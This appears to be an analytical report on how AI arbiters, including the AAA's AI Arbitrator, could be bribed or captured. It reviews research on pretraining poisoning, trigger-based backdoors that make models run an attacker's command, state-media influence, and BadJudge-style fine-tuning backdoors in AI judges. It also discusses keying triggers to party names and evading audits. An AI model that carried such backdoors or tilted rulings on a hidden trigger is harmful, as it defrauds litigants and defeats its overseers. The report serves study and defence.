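# Can an AI Arbiter Be Bribed? How an AI Judge Can Be Captured and What Protects It

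## What an AI arbiter is and what it would mean to bribe one

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides a dispute, claim, tender or bet, or drafts the decision for a person to sign. Most such systems, in use or under discussion, rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply to a user's input. One argument for using AI arbiters is that they don't take money. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Stanford University political economist Andrew Hall wrote that a language model acting as judge has no financial stake in the outcome and "can't be bribed".

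Hall had prediction markets in mind, where people bet on events and someone then has to rule on what happened. Traders put more than $200 million into one market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit to an event. The market first resolved to "yes". Holders of a crypto token called UMA, who vote on disputed outcomes, then contested the result, and it flipped to "no". Large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. Hall wants to remove that conflict of interest by committing to a particular AI model and set of instructions before betting opens.

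The claim is right in the narrow sense that a model owns no tokens and has no use for cash. But Hall concedes that an adversary could plant stories in the news sources a model consults, or tamper with its training data long in advance, though he thinks both are costlier and less certain than bribing a committee member. People would have to do those things, and people can be bribed, so the remaining question is whom a party could pay and what the payment would buy.

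### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a neutral outsider settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the resulting award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit founded in 1926, is one of the largest providers. The AAA's *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* reports 580,000 cases filed in 2025. In November 2025, the AAA opened an "AI Arbitrator" to the public, becoming the first major arbitral institution to do so, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025).

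The AAA built the arbiter with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). At least three organisations therefore shaped the arbiter before any party filed a claim.

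A case goes ahead only if both sides opt in. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The claimant uploads exhibits and legal authority, and the system writes descriptions of them that the claimant can edit. The respondent then files, and further replies may follow. The system draws up a conflict-of-interest checklist, the users confirm it, and the AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object. The model then summarises the whole case. The parties check the summary and comment on it, and the arbitrator reads both before confirming the structure of the legal analysis. The model writes that analysis and drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues.

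The parties can correct the summaries, but the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* states that they never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The outcome takes shape in those two documents. A party who suspected bias could not compare the draft with the final award and would have to rely on the human arbitrator's review.

The same page describes the AI as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. But Diana Didia, the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, says in its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that the AI differs from ordinary summarising software because it performs substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes. By her description, it is an AI arbiter in the sense used here, even though a human signs every award.

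The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, refined it with examples labelled by experts, and gave it a library of legal prompts. In these announcements, "trained" could mean that the awards changed the model itself or that they sit in a collection the software consults during a case, and an attacker would need different access for each. Before launch, the AAA tested the system against completed cases. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides for the United Nations' trade-law commission, gives the standard as parity with human arbitrators rather than perfection. That is a reasonable test of accuracy, but it would probably miss a system that was accurate in general and unfair only when one particular company was a party.

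At launch, the arbitrator took two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents, without having to judge the honesty of live witnesses. In mid-May 2026, the National Law Review still described it as a tool for construction claims of up to $25,000. The AAA's current page also lists commercial cases. The National Law Review described plans to add insurance disputes between payors and healthcare providers next, and multi-party and cross-border cases later.

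Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced a single award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster, but these figures started out as test results, since the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar ones in October 2025, before launch. With no awards being issued, a briber would have had almost nothing to gain from the system in its first months. The planned insurance cases would change that because of who appears in them.

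AI also enters decisions less formally, when a human arbitrator uses it to help draft. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* calls the first case of its kind, a party asked a court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. A Canadian decision has since set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring mistakes. In government, Albania has given an AI system the title of minister and a brief covering public tenders.

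### How a model produces a verdict

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine how it responds. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer (the company that makes the model) has it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in vast amounts of mostly public text. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In this way the model learns grammar, facts, legal reasoning and any slant in the text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as disputes paired with well-reasoned awards. The developer then freezes the weights, and deciding cases does not normally change them.

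When a dispute arrives, software assembles one long text. It opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for every case (the operator here is the AAA), which might set the order of issues or the burden of proof. The parties' filings follow. The software may also add documents fetched from a database or the web, such as statutes or earlier awards, a step called retrieval. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the draft is complete. Because instructions, exhibits and fetched documents all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, only markers in the text and the model's training in how to treat them distinguish the operator's instructions from a sentence in a party's exhibit.

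A compact way to write this is

$$R = P(X, C)$$

where $R$ is the result, $P$ is the model with its weights fixed, $X$ is the sample under judgment (here the parties' filings) and $C$ is the context, meaning everything else the model has in front of it. Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same $X$ and $C$ can give different rulings on different runs, so $R$ is strictly a draw from a range of possible results. An attacker therefore doesn't have to dictate any ruling. Moving the odds in close cases from 50% to 60% is worth money too, and is harder to notice.

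Five channels lead into this formula, each with its own set of people who can reach it.

| Channel | Where it enters | Who can reach it | Counterpart in the AAA's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | $P$, through the weights | Anyone whose published text a developer collects; whoever picks the fine-tuning examples | OpenAI's training data; past awards and expert labels, if they changed the weights |
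| System prompt | $C$ | The operator's staff and contractors | The library of legal prompts |
| Sources read | $X$ for filings, $C$ for retrieved documents | The parties; anyone who can edit or publish a source | Exhibits; the collections the system draws on |
| Updates | A new $P$, or a rewritten $C$ | The developer and the operator | Upgrades to the underlying model; revised prompts |
| The developer's interests | No term of their own; they act through whoever sets $P$ and $C$ | Owners and executives, and those with leverage over them | OpenAI, and by extension the AAA and its contractor |

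Design choices can narrow a channel without closing it. In *Designing AI for Trust*, the AAA describes restricting its models to defined collections of documents. If the restriction holds, a recently planted web page cannot reach the model during a case, but the restriction does not affect pages that entered OpenAI's training data years earlier. Updates are another weak spot. Didia observes in the same source that systems need to be validated again whenever the underlying model changes, and that many organisations do not know which models their tools run on.

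Filings are an unusual channel for influencing an AI arbiter, because the parties are supposed to use it. It has also become a little easier to use. In March 2026 the AAA announced a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's logic to one party's submissions and returns a confidential, non-binding outcome. Lawyers can use it to judge whether to settle, and presumably also to test which of two versions of the same argument gets a better outcome.

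The formula simplifies the AAA's system in a way that matters for capture. The system runs in steps, and the output of an early step becomes part of $C$ for the next. If the summary of the case leaves out an awkward letter, the analysis may never deal with it, and the draft award may still follow correctly from the summarised record. The parties' review of the summaries guards against this, but they have no similar review between the analysis and the draft, where only the arbitrator can object.

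### Bribery, capture, error and bias

To bribe an AI arbiter is to give money or some other benefit to a person who can affect $P$, $X$ or $C$, in return for output that favours a party. The recipient might be an engineer at the developer, a contractor who maintains the prompts, or the editor of a reference source. (A party could also bribe the human arbitrator who signs the award, in the old-fashioned way, and an AI draft does not remove that possibility.)

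Capture is broader than bribery. It means making an arbiter favour one party by controlling something that shapes its judgments, with or without a payment. An executive who has the system prompt rewritten to protect a subsidiary has captured the arbiter without bribing anyone. Hall gives a real example that did not involve an AI judge. A prediction market on territorial control in Ukraine was to resolve according to a particular online map, and somebody allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. The ruling would have followed the rules exactly and still favoured whoever controlled the map.

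Taken literally, that definition also covers ordinary advocacy, since every party controls its own filings and hopes they will shape the judgment. The useful distinction is between material that persuades on the merits and material that works only while it stays hidden or unchallenged. A strong brief keeps its force when the other side reads it, unlike a forged invoice or exhibit text addressed to the model instead of the arbitrator.

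Honest error and ordinary bias both occur without anybody arranging them. Honest errors, such as a misread delivery date, should hurt both sides over many cases, while ordinary bias consistently favors one side and can be large. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform. The versions agreed on 88. Of the other 11, ten moved from a win for the consumer to a win for the platform and one moved the other way, which raised the platform's win rate from 86% to 95%. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because the newer version applied a stricter and more consistent view of who had to prove what. There is no sign that anybody paid for the change, and a lawyer might even defend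 the stricter view as the better law.

The distinction between an innocent lean and capture matters for the choice of remedy, though it may not comfort a consumer who lost one of those ten cases. An operator can measure an error rate or an innocent lean on a set of test cases and correct for it, because the error won't adapt to avoid detection. Someone trying to capture an arbiter can study the test and arrange for the tilt to appear only outside it. Bribery and capture, the subject of this report, therefore need protections designed against an opponent. However, an innocent lean can become a means of capture without anyone changing the model's weights. This would have happened if the platform in the Wolters Kluwer experiment also had the power to choose the model, and chose the newer version because of those ten cases.

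### What deters a human judge, and what that leaves for a machine

The standard economic account of corruption goes back to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who in 1974 asked how to keep the people who enforce the law honest. An official who takes a bribe gains $B$. With probability $p$ somebody finds out, and the official loses $L$: the salary and pension, the career, perhaps liberty. The bribe fails to tempt when

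$$pL > B.$$

Becker and Stigler's best-known recommendation is therefore to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose income if dismissed, and to make the premium larger where bribes are large or detection is unlikely.

All figures in the following comparison are invented. Suppose an arbitrator would lose $2 million if exposed for taking a bribe, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The arbitrator's expected loss is then $200,000. In a dispute over $100,000, no sensible party would pay more than $100,000 to win, so no bribe they would offer could cover that loss. Small disputes before human arbitrators therefore have a good deal of protection against bribery.

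Suppose one AI arbiter decides 5,000 cases a year, with $100,000 at stake in each, and somebody tilts 1% of them. That would shift $5 million a year across 50 cases. To get the same result from human arbitrators, a party would have to corrupt 50 of them, or a smaller number repeatedly. At $200,000 a time, the bribes would come to $10 million, twice the gain, and the party would have to trust all of the arbitrators to keep quiet. With the AI arbiter, bribing one engineer with suitable access might be enough. If that engineer faces the same 10% risk of losing the same $2 million, the bribe would need to be a little over $200,000, and it would yield $5 million a year for as long as the change stays in place. Better detection alone would not remove the incentive. Even if exposure were certain, an engineer with $2 million to lose could rationally accept a bribe of $3 million, and the party paying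 it would come out ahead within a year, leaving aside its own penalties.

The 1% shift would also be hard to detect. Suppose a single company is a party to all 5,000 cases and would win half of them under honest judging. Its yearly total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 35 wins, so 50 extra wins would be only 1.4 standard deviations above average. Luck alone would produce a year at least that good about 8% of the time. Detecting the shift from the company's win rate would take several years of results and a reliable estimate of its honest win rate.

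The example assumes a beneficiary with many disputes. A homeowner with one claim against one builder can gain only one award, so the economics of bribery are much the same for them as with a human arbitrator. The $5 million is available only to an insurer, platform or large contractor that is on the same side of many disputes, or to a middleman who can sell outcomes to many parties. The AAA's move towards insurance disputes therefore matters more for bribery than its move from construction to general commercial cases, because the same payors are likely to keep returning. The sums are also smaller under the AAA's claim limit, which was $25,000 a case as of May 2026. At that limit, the example's invented volume and tilt would shift $1.25 million a year, still several times the engineer's price.

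In the inequality, a model's own $L$ is zero because it can't lose a salary or go to prison, so threatening it with dismissal would deter nobody. Its own $B$ is also zero, and Hall gets that part of the argument right. In some ways a model is easier to investigate than a corrupt judge. An auditor can run the same case through it twice with the parties' names exchanged, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the first hearing. But a bribed judge knows about the bribe and may confess, while a tilted model may contain no record of who tilted it or why.

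Deterrence has to target the people around the model instead, and $p$ and $L$ vary widely among them. If each of 20 people could make the change alone, the briber needs only the one with the lowest $pL$, perhaps a contractor whose engagement ends next month. Senior staff at the operator have more to lose, as does an institution such as the AAA, with its century-old reputation. A stranger who tries to influence the arbiter by publishing text on the public web, hoping a developer will collect it for pretraining, has no position to lose and can be penalized only if someone finds the text, works out its purpose and traces it to its author.

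## Poisoning the public text a model learns from

A stranger who can only publish text on the web has less access than any other attacker, and several things must happen before that text can sway a ruling. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) has to pick the text up, and the developer's filters have to let it through. The model has to learn the planted behaviour and keep it through the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. If the behaviour is a backdoor, its trigger must also appear in the case. The attacker controls what the text contains, where it is first published and perhaps whether the trigger appears, but not the crawling, filtering or training.

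### From a web page to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would fall away if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid disturbing real sites, they swapped planted comments into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The step that strips menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for formatting, language and quality then kept 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying these gives the chance that a randomly chosen page would carry the attacker's text into the training set:

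$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Graf and colleagues, allowing for a somewhat lower rate, estimate that an attacker would need to target 100,000 to 1 million pages to land 250 documents. That probably overstates the work, because most of those pages have no comment section and an attacker can skip them. Counting only pages with comments, the same figures imply about 6,300 posts. However, some sites will block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and other developers filter differently.

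Poisoned advertisements don't get into Common Crawl, because it saves a page before its adverts load. Wikipedia is a more promising target for an attacker. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic snapshots that developers download.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favoured one company over another, which are the kind a litigant would want to plant.

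### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, which is still 10 billion tokens in a training set of 10 trillion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers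 measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

At every model size, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough, with rises above 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones but were no harder to poison. For them, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000.

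Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data matters more as the training set grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% of the data would be about 155,000 documents in the 260-billion-token set and 6 million in a set of 10 trillion tokens. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker needs 250 in both, and collecting more of the web gives the attacker more places to publish them.

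Clean text doesn't dilute the poison, probably because the trigger appears nowhere else, so no clean document teaches the model a different way to continue after it. In fine-tuning, clean data can even strengthen a trigger's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, each requested by a user called Michael and written by a model told to answer everything in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the clean lists gave the model a contrast that let it attribute the German to the name rather than the task.

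However, some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the same number of examples produced attack success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on which ones were used. An attacker who posts on the public web doesn't fully control that choice, because filters remove some documents and the attacker can't choose which.

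Nor does a fixed count describe every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with general loss of quality, which it measures as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. The rise follows

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, and $C$ and $a$ vary with model size and with how far training has gone. So the share still matters when the damage is diffuse. A bias towards a well-known company may fall somewhere between the two cases, because the company's name, unlike a secret trigger, appears in a great deal of clean text that the planted text has to outweigh. An obscure company or a narrow technical question would presumably be easier.

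Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models write harmless gibberish. An arbiter that wrote gibberish would help, at most, a party that wanted delay. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German.

### What survives later training

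In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor more useful to an attacker through the whole process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They wanted the trigger to make the model issue a command to download and run the attacker's program.

The researchers tried two kinds of planted text. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a manual or a programmer's note about a routine repair. They then put every model through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement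 learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers.

The table shows the share of single attempts in which the models issued the command, averaged over three runs. In these runs, the planted text consisted of declarations, and the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic".

| Model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
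|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning activated the backdoor instead of removing it, because a raw model has not yet learned the format in which an assistant receives requests. Demonstrations worked far less well than declarations, succeeding 0.1% of the time at the largest model size after the final stage. Hu and colleagues report a headline success rate of about 92% for declarations, but that counts a success if any of 32 attempts works. An arbiter normally drafts an award once, so the single-attempt rate of 50.9% is the better guide. Luck also played a large part, and a real attacker gets only one run, with no control over it. The three runs at 4 billion parameters ended between 37.2% and 61.8%, and those at 1.7 billion between 1.5% and 25.7%.

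The choice of trigger matters a lot for an arbiter. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model issued the command in only 1.8% of attempts. The file paths worked much better, including paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. In a dispute, the obvious equivalent of a file path is a party's name, which is already in the file. When the model in the AAA's system summarises the case, it might drop a strange string from an exhibit, but it would keep the respondent's name. An operator could replace the names before the model reads anything, although exhibits tend to identify a company in many other ways. Ordinary accuracy tests would do little to reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

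The poisoning rates are less encouraging for an attacker. Hu and colleagues equate a rate of 0.01% with 50,000 documents, so their main experiments, at 0.1%, used about 500,000. When they planted only 250, the backdoor failed completely at every model size they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command in 0.07% of attempts. With 50,000, the rate was 2.24% at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.04% at 4 billion. This doesn't fit a requirement for either a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data, though these were single runs. The documents were also much shorter than Souly's 250, at around 200 tokens each, so the comparison isn't exact, but a behaviour that has to survive later training still seems to need far more poisoned text than gibberish does. At the survival rates for comments in the Graf study, an attacker would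 have to make nearly 13 million posts for 500,000 documents to survive.

### From a planted command to a biased ruling

Issuing a fixed command is also a simpler behaviour than weighing evidence unfairly. The BadJudge attack did bias AI judges, but it did so through fine-tuning data. The most similar pretraining experiments planted a preference for one company or product over another, with no trigger. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that such preferences survived fine-tuning and preference training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not.

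Graf and colleagues got a weaker result with pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison made their largest model prefer the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning, the gap between the poisoned and clean models was only 2.6 percentage points. The gap was about the same with a tenth or a hundredth of the poison, which suggests that the amount of poison explains little of it. That model had 1.3 billion parameters. A model with 65 million kept considerably more of the bias, so in this experiment fine-tuning removed the bias more easily from larger models, while the backdoor of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with model size. Nobody has yet shown which pattern a planted preference would follow in a model large enough to serve as an arbiter.

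The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on the scripted news, followed by standard fine-tuning in English. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text moved the answers in the same direction, but less.

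Additional pretraining on articles at the end probably affects a model more than the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens. But commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions in Chinese than in English, and across 37 countries, stronger state control of the media was associated with more favourable answers in the national language. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. They add that companies and interest groups could use the same mechanism, since they can also make large amounts of text freely available.

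Poisoning probably costs less in small languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter out sources they distrust, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing with Russian state propaganda. But a list of suspect sites would miss a lot, because other people copy the text elsewhere. Only 12% of the Chinese matches came from a known government or news site.

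A trade association can openly publish thousands of articles against a certain kind of insurance claim. Once a model has learned from those articles, a party in a dispute with one of the association's members can't see that they shaped the model's analysis, so it has no chance to answer them. It could have answered them if the member had put them in its brief.

### Is poisoning too costly and uncertain?

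In the a16z crypto article, Hall calls poisoning "costly and uncertain", partly because the attacker has to act far in advance. That argument holds for a party with one dispute. The text has to be online before the developer collects its data, and the developer then has to train and release the model before an operator can adopt it. A homeowner whose builder leaves a roof unfinished is too late to plant text, and could not have known earlier which model would decide the claim.

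An insurer knows it will be defending similar claims for years, and an industry or a state can plan that far ahead too. They don't need to know which model will be used, because developers draw training text from many of the same sources. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other widely used open training sets, so one poisoning campaign could reach many models.

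The attacker also faces less uncertainty than it seems, because they can wait to see whether the poison worked. Hall's plan to lock in the model before betting opens would help them, since they could test that model first and bet only if it has the planted bias. If the attempt failed, they would lose only the cost of publishing. In arbitration, the attacker would still need the other side to agree to the AI arbiter.

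The cost depends on whether a biased ruling takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data, which experiments haven't yet settled. At an invented price of ten cents each, the 13 million posts would cost about $1.3 million, well below the $5 million a year that a 1% tilt was worth in the earlier example. If the attacker instead needed the same share of a 10-trillion-token training set, the cost would be 100 times higher, at $130 million, and bribing an engineer would be far cheaper. Either campaign would leave millions of similar posts in public view. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to commit first, while the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

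## Fine-tuning access: backdoors and hidden loyalties

Someone who supplies the examples for an arbiter's fine-tuning doesn't have to plant posts for a crawler to find. The examples also already have the form an attacker wants, a dispute paired with a verdict. The timing helps the attacker too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that tampering is most likely to succeed at the end of training, when no later training can wear it away. An operator's own fine-tuning comes after the developer's training, so its effects should last at least until the next update.

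### Who can reach the tuning examples

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. Some can add training examples, and some can edit the model's weights. Others publish an adapter (a small file of weight changes that people add to their own copy of a model) or upload examples to a developer's fine-tuning service.

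Most people with fine-tuning access to an arbiter are ordinary staff and suppliers. The experts who label examples decide what counts as a good ruling. A contractor that builds the system may assemble the whole training set. An employee who runs the tuning can change examples after final review or replace the finished weights. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list insiders alongside nation-states among the likely attackers, and rate poisoned data as the main way to compromise a model.

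Customers of a fine-tuning service upload examples and get a private version of the model, so they can't affect anybody else's. But the customer may also operate the arbiter. A retailer could tune the arbiter that handles complaints against it, and still truthfully tell shoppers that the system runs on a famous company's model.

### The BadJudge experiment

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to bribing an AI judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies selected from 863, and among the attacks on judges it lists, only *BadJudge* planted a backdoor through training data.

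Tong and colleagues trained a judge to mark chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples. Each example contained a question, an answer, a reference answer, a marking rubric, and the feedback and score the judge should produce. The attacker also controlled a chatbot that the judge would mark, and trained it to include a trigger in everything it wrote. The poisoned examples paired the same trigger with the top score. The researchers gave the chatbot 80 test questions and had the judge mark its answers. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model they used as a yardstick, rated those answers at only about 1.6.

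In training, the judge's weights $\Theta$ settle where they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\Theta),y\big)+\frac{1}{|\tilde D'|}\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in\tilde D'} L\big(f(\tilde x;\Theta),\tilde y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the judge and $L$ measures how far its output is from the one in the example. The first sum runs over the $N$ examples in $D$, with inputs $x$ and honest outputs $y$. The second runs over the poisoned subset $\tilde D'$, where $\tilde x$ contains the trigger and $\tilde y$ is the top score. A judge can make both terms small by scoring normally unless the trigger appears, in which case it awards a 5. The formula gives the poisoned examples as much total weight as the clean ones. In an ordinary run on a mixed set, every example counts equally, so if 1% of the examples are poisoned, they get about 1% of the weight. That can still be enough to plant a backdoor,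 for the same reason that clean web text doesn't dilute one.

The main experiments poisoned 10% of the data and compared three levels of access. These are the results when the trigger was a rare, meaningless word:

| Access | What the attacker chooses | Average score, before and after | Answers given a 5 after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | The text of some examples | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% |
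| Annotator | The text and the scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25% |
| Weights | The text, the scores and which examples to poison | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% |

Tong and colleagues describe the first result as a 20% inflation, which must mean one point on a five-point scale, since the average rose by more than three-quarters. This result is also the least robust of the three. They tried two subtler triggers, a biblical prose style and a particular sentence structure, and with web access both slightly lowered the score. With annotator access, however, the biblical style raised the average to 4.62, higher than the rare word did.

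Although the attack is labeled "weights", the attacker in the experiment needed control only over the fine-tuning data, which anyone who assembles the tuning set has, and not direct access to the weights. The researchers poisoned only examples whose honest score was below 5, so that only the trigger could explain a top score.

With this full access, poisoning 1% of the data, or about 1,000 examples, roughly tripled the attacker's score, from 1.4 to 4.6. The paper's appendix gives 2.03 to 4.54 for what appears to be the same test. It also reports that the judge got worse at scoring clean answers, with its agreement with GPT-4o-mini falling from 45% to 22.5%. When 10% of the data was poisoned, agreement was back at 45%. Poisoning less of the data was therefore not necessarily harder to detect, though some of this may be noise because the test used 80 answers.

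The attack also worked on two other models of similar size, which ended with scores of 4.7 and 4.8. It still worked when the trigger was in the question (3.81) or the rubric (4.44) instead of the answer. In arbitration, the trigger could therefore be in the operator's own criteria and never appear in a filing. A separate test poisoned a program that ranks documents by relevance, which an arbiter with retrieval might use. The poisoned program put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of queries. A poisoned safety filter passed 83% of unsafe prompts, up from 45% before poisoning.

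Tong and colleagues also tested a judge that picks the better of two answers, the format most like arbitration. With full access and the rare word as the trigger, the judge's preference for the attacker rose from 22.5% to 95%, and poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to bring it to 98.8%. Annotator access did not raise it (27.5% before, 25% after), and web access raised it only from 18.8% to 31.2%. The subtler triggers backfired even with full access. In this format, the attack depended on control over the whole training set and on a conspicuous trigger.

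### Fifteen awards out of 1,500

If an operator tuned an arbiter on 1,500 past awards, about the number the AAA reports for its own system, 1% would be 15 awards, which a single arbitrator could have written. But 1% in BadJudge was 1,000 examples, so 15 may be too few to plant a backdoor if the count matters more than the share.

The evidence conflicts on how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor. In the SilentCall experiments, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, however large their share of the training data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) cites work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 were enough, but that was in a safety classifier, which judges whether text is harmful, a simpler decision than an award. An operator would also probably split each long award into several training examples and train on such a small set more than once, whereas Tong and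 colleagues made a single pass. If each award yielded ten examples and the model saw each one three times (both figures are invented), 15 awards would expose the model to the backdoor 450 times.

Fifteen altered awards might be easy to find. Suppose one contractor appears in 30 of the 1,500 awards and won 15 of them before any were altered. Reversing its losses would give it 30 wins out of 30, which would happen by luck about once in a billion if each case were a coin toss. Anyone who sorted the set by party would see it. The altered awards would also differ from the signed originals, but labels that experts wrote for the tuning set have no signed originals to check against.

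An insider who selects the awards can avoid forgery by leaving out the 15 that the contractor lost. The remaining documents are all genuine, but the contractor's name appears only beside victories. The web-text level of BadJudge is the best guide to what this could achieve, because there too the scores were correct and the trigger appeared only on answers that deserved a 5. That attack raised scores by one point out of five, with ten times the share of poisoned data. A gain that size would do little in hopeless cases but might be enough for a party that only wants to win close ones.

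Counting wins works only if the poison is visible in the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that poisoned tuning data can pass every data filter they tested.

### From chatbot answers to awards

The judge in BadJudge was crude even before it was poisoned. It gave the same mark as GPT-4o-mini 42.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random marking. A model good enough to draft awards might resist a backdoor better, or it might learn it faster. Li and colleagues ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so an operator who finds a fault after tuning can't assume that somebody planted it.

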